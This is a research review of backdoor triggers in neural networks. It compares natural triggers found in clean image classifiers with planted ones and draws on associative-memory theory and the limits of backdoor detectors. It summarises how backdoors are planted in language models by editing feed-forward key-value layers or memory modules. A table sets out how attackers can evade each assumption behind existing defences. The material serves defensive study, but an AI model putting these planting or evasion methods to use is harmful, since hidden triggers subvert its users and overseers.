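The result also has an implication that Tao and colleagues do not discuss. If the transformer's trigger works on 72.40% of ResNet-50's dog pictures, then ResNet-50 has a class-like trigger too, even though the search on ResNet-50 returned random pixels. Gradient descent stops at the first effective pattern it reaches, which in a convolutional network may often be noise. Finding a noise-like trigger therefore does not show that the network lacks class-like ones, because the recovered pattern also depends on the search.

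*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) supports this point with adversarial examples. The attack adjusts a compressed description of the image, which a generative network turns back into a picture, rather than adjusting pixels directly. This favours smooth changes over scattered dots. When the attack used ResNet-50 to compute the changes, they fooled four transformer-based networks 86.5% of the time on average, 13.7 percentage points more than with earlier methods. According to the paper, direct changes to pixels overfit to one architecture, whereas smooth, coherent changes match features that convolutional networks and transformers share. This explanation is an interpretation of the success rates, and the study concerns single images, but it suggests that a trigger search that favours smooth patterns would find more triggers that carry over to other networks.

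### When a pattern looks like its target class

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, give a striking example of a class-like trigger. They ran Neural Cleanse, the scanner that looks for unusually small masks, on a CIFAR-10 network, and it recovered a pattern that resembled an aeroplane. Stamping the pattern on other pictures made the network answer "aeroplane" almost every time, although no attacker had planted a trigger for that class. (The network may have had a planted trigger for a different class, so this is a natural trigger for a class nobody attacked and not necessarily one in a clean network.)

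A pattern that arose by accident in the weights would be unlikely to look like an aeroplane, so the example favours the class-specific view. But it is one picture from one network, and Lukas and Kerschbaum did not try the pattern on others. They connect it with universal perturbations, which are found by minimising the same loss as in Neural Cleanse. Several years of earlier research on how universal perturbations work bears on how much can be inferred from a pattern's appearance.

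An early paper, *With friends like these who needs adversaries*, by Jetley and colleagues, examined how a network's class scores change as an image moves in particular directions through the space of possible images. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) credit Jetley and colleagues with finding that universal perturbations behave like features of a certain class. They make the stronger claim that such a perturbation is itself a feature, whatever image it is added to.

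Their method compares the network's response to the sum of two inputs with its response to each input alone. Let *a* be an image, *b* a perturbation and *c* = *a* + *b* their sum. Running all three through the network gives three lists of raw class scores, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$, with one entry per class. Zhang and colleagues then compute the Pearson correlation

$$r(L_b, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_b, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_b}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

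and the same quantity for $L_a$ and $L_c$. A correlation near 1 means that the scores for the sum rise and fall with the scores for that input, and one near 0 means that the input has left hardly any trace.

To check the measure, they added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and ran the sums through VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two originals, and in 96% of those, that original also had the higher correlation with the sum. As expected, random noise of moderate strength contributed little, and the scores for the noisy image still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the original.

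A universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" reversed this. The network's scores for the sum of the image and the perturbation followed the perturbation's own scores, and their correlation with the image's scores was close to 0. A person still sees the original subject in the picture, but the image affects the network's scores like random noise. Perturbations computed for a single image seem to work only in combination with that image, since the scores they produced alone had little to do with the scores for the sum.

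If images act only as noise to the perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should matter little. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by computing targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images. These performed comparably to perturbations from the best methods that use the original training images. An attacker looking for a natural trigger may therefore not need images of the right classes.

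The correlations come from the same network used to compute the perturbation, so these results don't show that different networks share it. "Feature" here means something that this network uses as evidence for sea lions, and other networks might not. On its own, the result is compatible with a network-specific trigger.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested this directly. They used a reduced version of ImageNet with ten broad classes and a ResNet-18 network. For a target class *t*, they searched for the perturbation δ that minimises

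$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(t, f(x+\delta))\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where ε limits the overall size of the change. The resulting patterns are faint, but when magnified they show dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars.

The network also responds to these recognisable parts. Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares out of a perturbation and tested each one alone. The squares that most resembled the target class had the highest success rates. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the picture, as a real object would. By contrast, the success rate of perturbations made for a single image fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

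The universal perturbations look like class patterns, but they were much less effective on other networks than single-image perturbations, which look like noise. Park and colleagues tested both kinds on a second ResNet-18, trained from different random weights, and on a VGG16, and found this difference on both networks for all ten target classes.

A second test measured how well the perturbations alone could teach a network to recognise genuine members of a class. Park and colleagues gave each training image a new label chosen at random, then added a perturbation aimed at that label. Because the labels were unrelated to the images, only the perturbations could indicate them. They trained new networks on these data and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy reached 74.5% with single-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, the latter not far above the 10%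 expected by chance.

The more images a single perturbation had to work on, the less of this information it contained. Accuracy was 57.4% for eight images, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Making each perturbation for images of only one class, like a trigger aimed at a single victim class, hardly helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%.

This complicates the conclusion from the vision transformer, where only the class-like trigger carried over. The two findings are compatible, because Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with single-image ones, not with noise-like triggers that work on many images. Their perturbations were also faint, and a bright patch may hold more of what different networks recognise. Still, they found that a pattern can look like its class and carry over poorly. The aeroplane pattern's shape is a reason to expect other CIFAR-10 networks to respond to it, but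 only testing it on them would show whether they do.

### Starting from the dataset

All these searches begin with a trained network, so they can find only patterns that network responds to. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) asked whether the statistics of the dataset were enough to find attack patterns. Earlier attacks had mostly obtained their patterns by optimising against the victim network or a stand-in for it. Mandal and colleagues instead analysed ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, removed those whose link could be due to chance, and only then tested the rest on networks.

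Removing chance links matters because ImageNet has so many labels. Suppose someone checks 100 candidate patterns against each of the 1,000 labels and accepts any link that would arise by chance only 1% of the time. That makes 100,000 comparisons, and about 1,000 would pass even if no pattern were related to any label. Without statistical controls, a researcher could then try all of these links on a network, keep the ones that happened to work and attribute their effect to the dataset.

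Mandal and colleagues report that the remaining patterns changed the networks' predictions predictably. The effects appeared across different architectures and were more targeted than those of generic corruptions such as blur, which damage an image without favouring a particular class. Because the patterns did not come from any one network's weights, a shared response to them is more direct evidence for the influence of the data than the transfer of a trigger found by optimisation. It still does not establish that the patterns are class-specific. A pattern can be strongly linked to a label in ImageNet because of how people photographed or collected the images, and Mandal and colleagues describe the patterns as spurious structure that a dataset audit should look for.

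According to an online summary of the paper by Mandal and colleagues, the patterns raised the rank of the target class, brought it into the top few answers and increased the number of images wrongly assigned to it, but they did not consistently make it the network's first answer. The attack success rate counts only first answers, so a pattern that lifts "junco" from 300th place to third would have a large effect on the scores but a success rate of zero. Patterns of this strength would not meet Tao and colleagues' definition of a trigger, which requires the network to assign most stamped images to the target class. The results show that label-linked patterns in ordinary data can push different networks towards the same class, but the triggers strong enough to control the first answer have so far come from searches that optimise against a network.

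## Classification as pattern matching and associative memory

Natural triggers often work on networks other than the one that produced them, and patterns linked to a label in the training photographs can shift the predictions of several networks towards that label. One explanation for both is that a classifier compares each input with patterns it acquired during training and outputs the class that matches best. A strong enough piece of one of those patterns can then produce a match on almost any picture. This description is literally true of some linear classifiers.

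### Class weights as templates

A linear classifier has no middle layers. It holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each class *k*, multiplies the weights by the input number by number, adds up the products and answers with the class that has the highest total. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, assume that the weights are a weighted sum of the class's own training examples:

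$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i, \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0$$

Each $y_i$ is one training example of class *k*, written as a list of numbers, and $\gamma_i$ sets how much it counts. They give two training methods for which this holds. A perceptron goes through the examples one at a time and, whenever it gets one wrong, adds that example to the weights of the correct class. A linear support vector machine gives weight only to the examples nearest the boundary between classes. Both methods produce a template that blends examples of the class, and the score measures how well the input lines up with that template.

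(The usual perceptron for several classes also subtracts the example from the weights of the class it wrongly chose. The template then records what sets a class apart from the others as well as what its members look like, so it need not look like a member.)

The margin of class *a* over class *b* is the difference between their scores. Adding a pattern *p* to the input changes this margin by

$$p \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

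and the original picture does not appear in the expression. A pattern that adds 9 to the margin on one image adds 9 on every image, which is the uniformity that Tao and colleagues require of a trigger.

Suppose an input has only three numbers, which measure cat-like features, dog-like features and the presence of a yellow square. Ordinary training gives $w_{cat} = (4,1,0)$ and $w_{dog} = (1,4,0)$. The last weight is zero in both because no training photograph contained the square. An attacker who tampers with the training data changes the cat weights to (4,1,5) and leaves the dog weights alone.

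| Input | Cat score, clean network | Cat score, tampered network | Dog score, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog picture (1,3,0) | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Dog picture plus (3,0,0) | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Dog picture plus (0,0,2) | 7 | 17 | 13 |

The pattern (3,0,0) is a natural trigger. It consists of cat-like features, raises the cat score by 12 and the dog score by 3, and works equally well in both networks. The pattern (0,0,2) is a planted trigger, which makes the tampered network classify the dog as a cat but has no effect in the clean one.

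Yang and colleagues write the tampered weights as the ordinary sum plus a term $\alpha b$, where *b* is a training sample that contains the trigger. In a real attack, *b* might be a picture of a dog with the square stamped on it, so it would also add some dog-like features to the cat weights, but the example leaves these out.

In a real image network, stamping a patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so a pixel changes by *m*(δ − *x*), which depends somewhat on the picture underneath. More importantly, a deep network applies such templates only in its last layer, to internal features instead of pixels. The margin formula still holds there, but the patch must first pass through all the earlier layers, and no simple formula gives its effect on the features.

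### The Hopfield network

A linear classifier has one template per class. An associative memory can store many patterns, and when it receives a partial or noisy input it returns the stored pattern that matches best. The classic example is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982. It has *N* neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. To store the patterns $\xi^1, \xi^2, \ldots$, the network sets the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j* to

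$$T_{ij} = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$$

The connection $T_{ij}$ between neurons *i* and *j* is positive if they have the same value in most patterns and negative if they have different values in most. To recall a pattern, the network starts from the input and updates one neuron at a time. Each update sets neuron *i* to the sign of the weighted sum $\sum_j T_{ij}\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the current value of neuron *j*.

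Take four neurons and one stored pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1). If the input is (−1, 1, −1, −1), the first neuron is wrong. Its weighted sum is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it switches to +1 and the network has recovered the pattern. Each update lowers, or at least does not raise, a quantity called the energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i T_{ij}\sigma_j$$

In the example, the energy falls from −2 to −8. Recall is like a ball rolling downhill into the nearest valley, with a stored pattern at the bottom of each valley. The starting points that lead to the same valley form its basin of attraction.

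The network can hold only about 0.14*N* random patterns. Beyond that, neighbouring valleys merge to form spurious states, which are stable but match none of the stored patterns.

Some of them are useful. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, studied what happens when the stored patterns are noisy copies of a common original. The network may forget every copy and form a single strong valley at the original, although it never received it. They call such a state a prototype. Its strength is proportional to

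$$M(1-2q)^2$$

where *M* is the number of copies and *q* is the probability that the noise flips any one neuron. With 100 copies and a fifth of the neurons flipped, the strength is 36. With half of the neurons flipped, the copies have nothing in common and the strength is zero.

The effect is large in practice. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025), the same researchers stored 2,000 patterns, 100 noisy copies of each of 20 originals, in networks of 256 neurons, each of which can store about 35 random patterns. None of the 2,000 patterns was stable, but prototypes were, as were other spurious states comparable in number to the stored patterns.

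Pham (2026) concludes in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that generalisation begins when this kind of overloading creates new valleys close to examples the network has never seen. This can happen when the stored patterns share an underlying structure. The network would then recognise new members of a class for the same reason that it has stable patterns nobody stored.

Natural triggers are loosely similar to prototypes. A prototype resembles the members of its class, as the antlers and the junco's beak do, while a spurious mixture of unrelated patterns may resemble nothing. But a trigger is a fragment that moves another picture into the wrong basin, not a stable state itself. The parallel is also inferred from how the two systems work and has not been shown by experiment.

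### From features to prototypes

The Hopfield network is too small to classify photographs. The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so a network with one neuron per pixel could hold about 110 random patterns, while the training set has 60,000 images. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, removed this limit by changing the energy. Apart from a constant factor, the original energy adds up the squares of the overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern. They replaced the square with a higher power *n*:

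$$E = -\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu\cdot\sigma), \qquad F(x) = x^n \text{ for } x \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A higher power *n* gives the best match much more weight than the others. If the state has an overlap of 10 with one pattern and 8 with another, their contributions are 100 and 64 when *n* = 2, so the second still has a large effect. When *n* = 20, the first contribution is about 87 times the second. Interference between patterns therefore falls as *n* rises, and the number of patterns a network of *N* neurons can store grows as $N^{n-1}$. If recall must be perfect, a network of 100 neurons can store about 11 patterns for *n* = 2, 360 for *n* = 3 and 7,240 for *n* = 4.

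To classify digits, Krotov and Hopfield combined the pixels and ten label neurons, one per digit, into a single state. The image is a partial pattern and the label is the missing part, which the network fills in with one update. It learned 2,000 stored patterns by ordinary gradient descent instead of copying them from the training images. The output for class α is approximately

$$c_\alpha = g\Big[\sum_\mu \xi_\alpha^\mu\, f\big(\xi^\mu\cdot v\big)\Big]$$

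where *v* is the image, *g* is a smooth version of the sign function and *f* is the derivative of *F*. This is also the formula for an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The pixel part of each stored pattern supplies the weights into a hidden neuron, and the label part supplies the weights out of it. The commonest activation function in image networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. It corresponds to *n* = 2.

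The patterns the network stores depend on *n*. At *n* = 2 or 3, the patterns, which Krotov and Hopfield call features, do not look like digits, and most count as evidence for three to five different classes. At *n* = 30, most are recognisable as whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% count towards a single class. On over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other stored pattern contributed even 90% as much as the strongest one. The network then classifies by finding one prototype instead of adding up features, but its accuracy is almost the same, with error rates between 1.4% and 1.8% for every *n* tested from 2 to 30.

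Dense memories and the original Hopfield network form similar prototypes through different processes. In the original Hopfield network, prototypes form because noisy copies reinforce one another, while in a dense memory a steep energy function favours stored patterns that each contain a whole digit.

### Adversarial inputs to dense memories

In a second paper, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) looked for the images that these networks match best to each digit. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the network gave the answer they wanted. This is close to trigger inversion, except that the pattern isn't added to an existing image and its size isn't limited. The search produced speckled noise at *n* = 2 and 3, and plausible handwritten digits at *n* = 20 and 30.

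They also changed genuine digits until the network was exactly undecided between the correct class and its second choice. At low *n*, the change looked like a little noise. At *n* = 30, the picture looked like two digits merged together, or like one digit with a faint second digit on top, and a person might have trouble classifying it too.

The noise did not carry over to networks with high *n*. The *n* = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images just past the boundary of the *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 networks. The noise images that the *n* = 2 network classified with 98.5% confidence got about 10% confidence from the networks with *n* = 20 and 30, which is chance level for ten classes. The digit-like images from the *n* = 30 network worked on all the other networks.

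Krotov and Hopfield describe these models as "robust" in their title, but images made on the *n* = 30 network fool that network almost every time, because they moved every image past the boundary of the network that produced it. The improvement is that those images contain visible parts of the target class. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, objects that claims of greater robustness and closeness to human vision lack empirical support. The objection seems right about human vision, because the comparison rests on how a few images look, not on tests with people. It is too harsh about transfer between networks, which Krotov and Hopfield measured directly, although only on digits and on small networks without convolutional layers.

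A later analysis gives a formula for how much corruption a dense memory can withstand. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) considers an adversary that attacks in rounds while the memory tries to recover a pattern. In each round it flips neurons that are currently correct, and the number it flips is a share ρ of all the neurons in the network. It predicts that recovery fails above

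$$\rho^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma - n(n-1)\alpha\big)$$

where γ is the initial overlap with the pattern and α measures how many patterns the memory holds relative to its size. With *n* = 3, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.005, the limit is 28.5% of the neurons in each round. A fuller memory tolerates less. The result is about recovering patterns, not assigning labels, so it does not give the size of a trigger.

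### Attention and key-value memories

Transformers contain a similar mechanism in their attention layers, which combine pieces of information according to how well each matches a query. As Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Hopfield Network*, Ramsauer and colleagues connected attention to associative memory with the retrieval rule $y = \Xi\,\mathrm{softmax}(\Xi^{\top}x)$, in which the columns of Ξ are the stored patterns. The rule computes the overlap of the query *x* with each pattern, turns the overlaps into weights that sum to 1 and returns the weighted average of the patterns. Overlaps of 10 and 8 become weights of about 88% and 12%, so the best match dominates, as in a dense memory. However, the patterns in an attention layer are usually other parts of the same input, not classes learned in training, so the rule doesn't by itself explain triggers for a class.

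The feed-forward layers of a transformer are closer to the template picture. According to *MEGen* (2024), Geva and colleagues view these layers as storing knowledge in pairs of keys and values. The first set of weights compares the input with many keys, and the resulting activations determine how much of each corresponding value the second set adds to the output. This is the one-hidden-layer formula, with a hidden neuron's incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value. A trigger in such a layer would be an input that activates the keys whose values favour the target class.

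Pham warns against taking the analogy too far, because there is no reason to expect an ordinary feed-forward network to follow the slope of any energy function. He instead calls a system an associative memory if it forms basins of attraction around data, with or without an energy function. An image classifier meets even this looser definition only by analogy, because it runs once and stops rather than settling into a basin.

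### A natural trigger for every class

Leaving aside the constants that some classifiers add to the scores, every class that a linear network can predict has a trigger that works on every image. If the network correctly classifies a real picture of a cat, $x^*$, then the picture's cat score is higher than its score for any other class *b*, so $x^*\cdot(w_{cat}-w_b)$ is positive for every *b*. Adding a strong enough copy of $x^*$ to any other picture therefore makes "cat" the highest-scoring class. The same argument applies to every other class that the network can predict.

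Changing the network's prediction by adding a pattern is almost trivial if the pattern's size is unlimited. A bright enough picture of a cat on top of a dog is a picture of a cat, so "cat" is the correct label. It is more useful to know whether a small part of the cat is enough. The margin formula shows that a small pattern works best where the two templates differ most, but it doesn't determine how concentrated that difference is, which has to be measured in experiments.

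Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, searched for one small pattern per class in clean ResNet-50 networks. They covered all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 50 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, many more targets per network than Tao and colleagues tried. Their method resembles trigger inversion, but it learns only a mask that selects which pixels to keep from an existing picture, called the canvas, so it cannot choose its own colours. They ran the search on a fifth of the test images and tried the selected pixels on the rest.

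Zhao and colleagues divided each pattern's success rate on images of other classes by the network's accuracy on genuine members of the target class. Averaged over the classes, patterns covering 5% of the image made the network predict the target class about 60% as reliably as genuine members did. The patterns contained rough shapes related to their classes, and some ImageNet patterns showed the object several times in different places. They conclude that a network can learn a backdoor from clean data, with the pattern as its trigger.

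This is good evidence that classes generally have natural triggers of some strength, rather than just a few odd classes. The test is also conservative because it used only pixels from one canvas, and a search that could choose its own colours would probably find stronger patterns. But 60% is an average over classes, and 5% is large compared with the 0.9% patch that Tao and colleagues found for VGG16, so the results do not show that every class has a trigger small and strong enough to interest an attacker.

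### Similar classes and smaller triggers

Similar templates alone don't make the required trigger smaller. If the cat weights in the example were (2,3,0), closer to the dog weights of (1,4,0), the dog picture (1,3,0) would score 11 for cat instead of 7, and the gap to the dog score would shrink from 6 to 2. But a pattern of a given size would also change the gap less, because the change depends on the difference between the templates. The shortest pattern that closes the gap is (1,−1,0) in both cases.

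The prediction follows if the templates also describe where the pictures lie. Suppose each template is the average of its class's examples, and all the averages have the same length. For a picture equal to the dog average, the gap between the two scores is

$$w_{dog}\cdot(w_{dog}-w_{cat}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|w_{dog}-w_{cat}|^2$$

A pattern of length 1 that points in the best direction closes $|w_{dog}-w_{cat}|$ of this gap, so the pattern needs a length of

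$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|w_{dog}-w_{cat}|$$

This is half the distance between the two averages, about 2.1 with the original weights. Pictures of similar classes lie closer together, so less has to change.

Several known triggers fit this. Hummingbirds and juncos are both small birds, and the two TrojAI traffic signs differed only in a central symbol. But researchers noticed these examples rather than finding them by sampling class pairs. Some of the strongest triggers fit less well. The VGG16 patch works on most of the images in 1,000 classes, nearly all of which look nothing like its target. The DenseNet-161 trigger that Tao and colleagues found makes the model classify every test image of a cat as a bird, although cats and birds are not especially alike.

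*DECK* (2022) measures a network's class distance by searching for triggers between pairs of classes and averaging how much they have to change the images. Networks with larger class distances were harder to attack. But class distance is itself a measure of trigger size, so this result compares one network with another and doesn't show that pairs of similar classes have smaller triggers.

*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses distances between classes in a network's internal features to predict which classes an adversary can fool most easily. This is closer to the prediction, but it concerns adversarial attacks in general, not triggers that work on many images. The prediction is plausible but largely untested. A direct test would find the smallest natural trigger for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and compare its size with an independent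 measure of how similar the two classes are.

### A planted trigger as one more association

In the tampered linear network, the attacker adds a term to the weights and the original terms remain. Natural triggers from the clean network should therefore still work in the tampered one, but the planted trigger should do nothing in the clean network.

Zhao and colleagues' search revealed the planted trigger for the attacked class in backdoored networks, and shapes related to each class in clean ones. This fits the idea of an added association, as do the neurons in BadNets that responded only to the planted trigger. But these results do not establish the asymmetry. A direct test would try the same natural and planted triggers on a network before and after tampering.

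Some papers also link associative memory to backdoors directly, but they concern planted triggers in language models. *BadEdit* (2024) treats a backdoor as a shortcut between a trigger and an output, similar to a key-value pair in a feed-forward layer, and plants one by editing the weights of such layers. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) shows mathematically that such edits leave the old association in memory and add a new value that counteracts it.

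The most direct experiment is in *BadEngram* (2026), which studies a language model with a separate memory module. With a backdoor planted in the module, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 96.60% of the time. When the experimenters left the trigger in the text but made the module look up the entries for the same text without the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.13%. Replacing the module's output with its output for the trigger-free text reduced the rate to 0.08%. The backdoor in this model therefore works by retrieving entries from the memory module.

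That result comes from a model built with a distinct memory, so it doesn't show that an ordinary image network stores a planted trigger separately. Calling a backdoor "one more association" is also a simplification. *BadEdit* uses several key-value pairs for a single backdoor because the trigger has to work in many contexts. An attacker can also choose a trigger made of features the network already uses, so that the new term overlaps with the old ones.

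With those qualifications, the evidence supports treating a planted trigger as an added association, at least in language models. None of these studies of key-value memories tests a natural trigger, so the claim that a natural trigger works by partly matching an association the network learned from clean data is an inference from the linear case and from experiments such as those of Zhao and colleagues.

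### Triggers that look like noise

If a network stores pictures of its classes, its natural triggers should look like parts of those pictures. The antlers, the beak and many of Zhao and colleagues' patterns do, but the random pixels from ResNet-50 and the mostly blue patches don't, which is hard to explain with a simple version of the matching account.

Dense associative memory suggests an explanation for noise-like triggers. A network with *n* = 2 stores features that serve several classes, and the inputs it matches best look like noise even though it classifies digits well. ResNet and VGG networks use the ReLU, which is the *n* = 2 case, so one would expect them to have noise-like triggers. Krotov and Hopfield changed only the network and trained on the same digits each time, so their results show that a noise-like pattern need not come from anything noise-like in the training images.

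This also resembles the earlier transfer results between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, where the noise-like trigger rarely carried over and the class-like one did. Attention's steep weighting of the best match may put the transformer nearer the high-*n* end, but the two kinds of network differ in many other ways, and the equivalence that Krotov and Hopfield derived covers only a single hidden layer. They also found that steeper activation functions helped standard deep networks resist adversarial inputs, but less than their own model did, so steepness alone does not explain their model's robustness.

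If class-like triggers indicate stored prototypes and noise-like triggers indicate stored features, the account is compatible with either kind of trigger. Predicting what a trigger will look like would require a separate measure of where a deep network lies between storing prototypes and storing features. Krotov and Hopfield have such measures for their own networks, such as the number of classes each stored pattern supports, but these don't carry over directly to networks with dozens of layers.

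### Biased data, invisible features and geometry

The matching account describes how a pattern produces an answer, but it does little to explain why training stored that pattern instead of another. Other explanations address that question.

Networks learn shortcuts from biased collections of photographs. Suppose that most of the cat pictures in a training set show a certain carpet, and the third number in the example measures the carpet. Training on unpoisoned data might then give $w_{cat} = (4,1,2)$. Adding (0,0,4) to the dog picture gives a score of 15 for cat and 13 for dog, so the carpet is a natural trigger although it isn't part of any cat. The arithmetic is the same as for the planted square, but the third weight comes from the bias in the photographs instead of from an attacker.

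Shortcuts explain the blue patches well, and perhaps the antlers. They complement the matching account by explaining what goes into the template. Removing the bias and retraining the network would test whether bias is the whole cause. If it is, the network's natural triggers should mostly disappear. If the matching account is right, the carpet would stop working as a trigger but cat-like features would still work, because the network could not recognise cats without them.

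Another explanation comes from work on adversarial examples. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn features that are useful for prediction but that small perturbations can disturb. People may be unable to see these features. A pattern that looks like noise could therefore carry real information about the class, which would explain noise-like triggers without a theory of memory.

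The evidence suggests that this applies better to perturbations made for a single image than to triggers. In Park and colleagues' experiments, new networks learned far more about genuine photographs from single-image perturbations than from universal ones. Universal perturbations resemble natural triggers more closely, and they seem to contain little of this hidden information. The experiments did not include patches or photo filters, which might differ.

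A geometrical explanation is based on the boundaries between classes instead of the features. In *With friends like these who needs adversaries*, Jetley and colleagues found that particular directions in the space of possible images tend to be associated with particular classes, and that the directions in which a network is most vulnerable are also the ones it uses to classify. This is exactly true in a linear classifier, because the direction $w_a - w_b$ both separates the two classes and is the shortest route from one to the other. The geometrical explanation thus extends the template calculation to deep networks without requiring any part of them to be a memory.

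*Adversarial Examples* describes a related conjecture, that adversarial inputs exploit the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks. The survey discusses networks with strongly non-linear units as a test. These networks have low confidence when an attack fools them, but this does not solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues argue that universal perturbations exploit regions the network has not learned properly, while their own patterns use what it has learned well. This is hard to reconcile with Jetley and colleagues' finding, or with Zhang and colleagues' result that a universal perturbation acts as a feature of its target class. Zhao and colleagues' search favours recognisable patterns and builds them from real photographs, so their patterns may look different from universal perturbations because of the search, not because the network has two separate weaknesses.

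If the geometrical account is right, training cannot remove all natural triggers without removing directions the network needs for classification. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' tests of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, in which even the most strongly trained network still had a patch trigger, though a large one.

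## Whether a planted trigger can be told from a natural feature at all

Natural triggers seem to rely on features that a network also uses to classify ordinary images. A planted trigger gives the network one more such feature, so there may be no difference for a detector to find. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that there is none unless the detector makes assumptions about the data or the attack. Their argument concerns a user who has the training set and wants to find the planted examples in it. A scanner has only the trained network, so applying the argument to scanners takes an extra step.

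### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

The argument starts from a broad definition of a feature as any function that takes an image and returns 1 or 0. For example, a feature might return 1 exactly when the image contains cat ears. Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature that returns 1 exactly when the image contains the trigger.

An attacker can choose a trigger that might well occur in clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats, pasted them onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every label in this training set is correct, and a few cats in hats would not look suspicious. The pasted hats look somewhat artificial, but better photo editing could fix that. In Wenger and colleagues' experiment with jeans, by contrast,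 the trigger depended on false labels, which a careful auditor could find.

The last premise is that unmodified data contain features that work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as a tennis ball, and the antlers that ABS found have a similar effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

Suppose one person photographs cats that happen to wear hats, while an attacker adds hats to another collection of cat photos, and the two training sets come out identical. Only their origins differ, and a detector cannot determine those from the data. It has to give the same answer for both sets, so it is wrong about one of them.

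The examples show that planted triggers can overlap with natural features, but not that most do. A yellow square on mislabelled stop signs is still easy to tell from a hat on a cat. The argument rules out a detector that works for every trigger and every dataset.

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, avoids this problem by assuming that the uncorrupted data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a roughly normal one. Corrupted points can then stand out. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that hardly any such description exists for collections of photographs.

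### The assumptions behind existing defences

If detection requires assumptions, every defence that works must rely on some. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions, each of which gives an attacker a way to avoid detection.

| Assumption | How defences use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples are separate from clean ones in the network's internal features | They remove outliers among the features | The attacker designs planted examples that blend in |
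| The trigger has a certain shape or size | They search for such patterns, as Neural Cleanse does for small ones | The attacker uses an inconspicuous trigger of another kind, such as a hat |
| Planted examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | They look for examples that do not help with the rest | The attacker keeps the labels correct, so the planted examples may help |
| The features needed for good accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker can alter | They train networks on separate parts of the data and combine the answers | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a few planted examples |

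The assumptions that lead to these missed attacks can also produce false positives. The natural patch in VGG16 is smaller than many planted triggers, and an unusual but genuine group of photographs could form its own cluster in a network's features.

### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To make this precise, they define the support of a feature φ as the set Φ(*S*) of examples in the training set *S* that have the feature. They then consider networks trained on random subsets *S'* of the data and define

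$$g(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;|\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big]$$

Here *f*(*z*; *S'*) is the margin on example *z*, meaning the score of its labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. So *g*(*k*) is the average margin on examples with the feature when the network has trained on exactly *k* others that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

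$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If the average margin on hat pictures is 1.5 after training with 40 of them and 1.7 after training with 41, then *s*(40) = 0.2. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra picture of it improves the network's answers on the breed a lot, whereas one more picture containing grass makes little difference.

For a planted trigger, *g*(0) is low, because a network that has never trained on the trigger does not give the attacker's answer. If the attack works, *g* is high when all the planted examples are included, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. This is the main reason Khaddaj and colleagues give for their assumption, but it shows only that the trigger is strong at some value of *k*. The assumption requires that, at the particular *k* where the detector measures strength, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of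 supporting examples.

### The experiments with 100,000 networks

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as class 0 and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. As the number of training images with the square increased, the margin on images with the square rose steadily, while the margin on ordinary images hardly changed.

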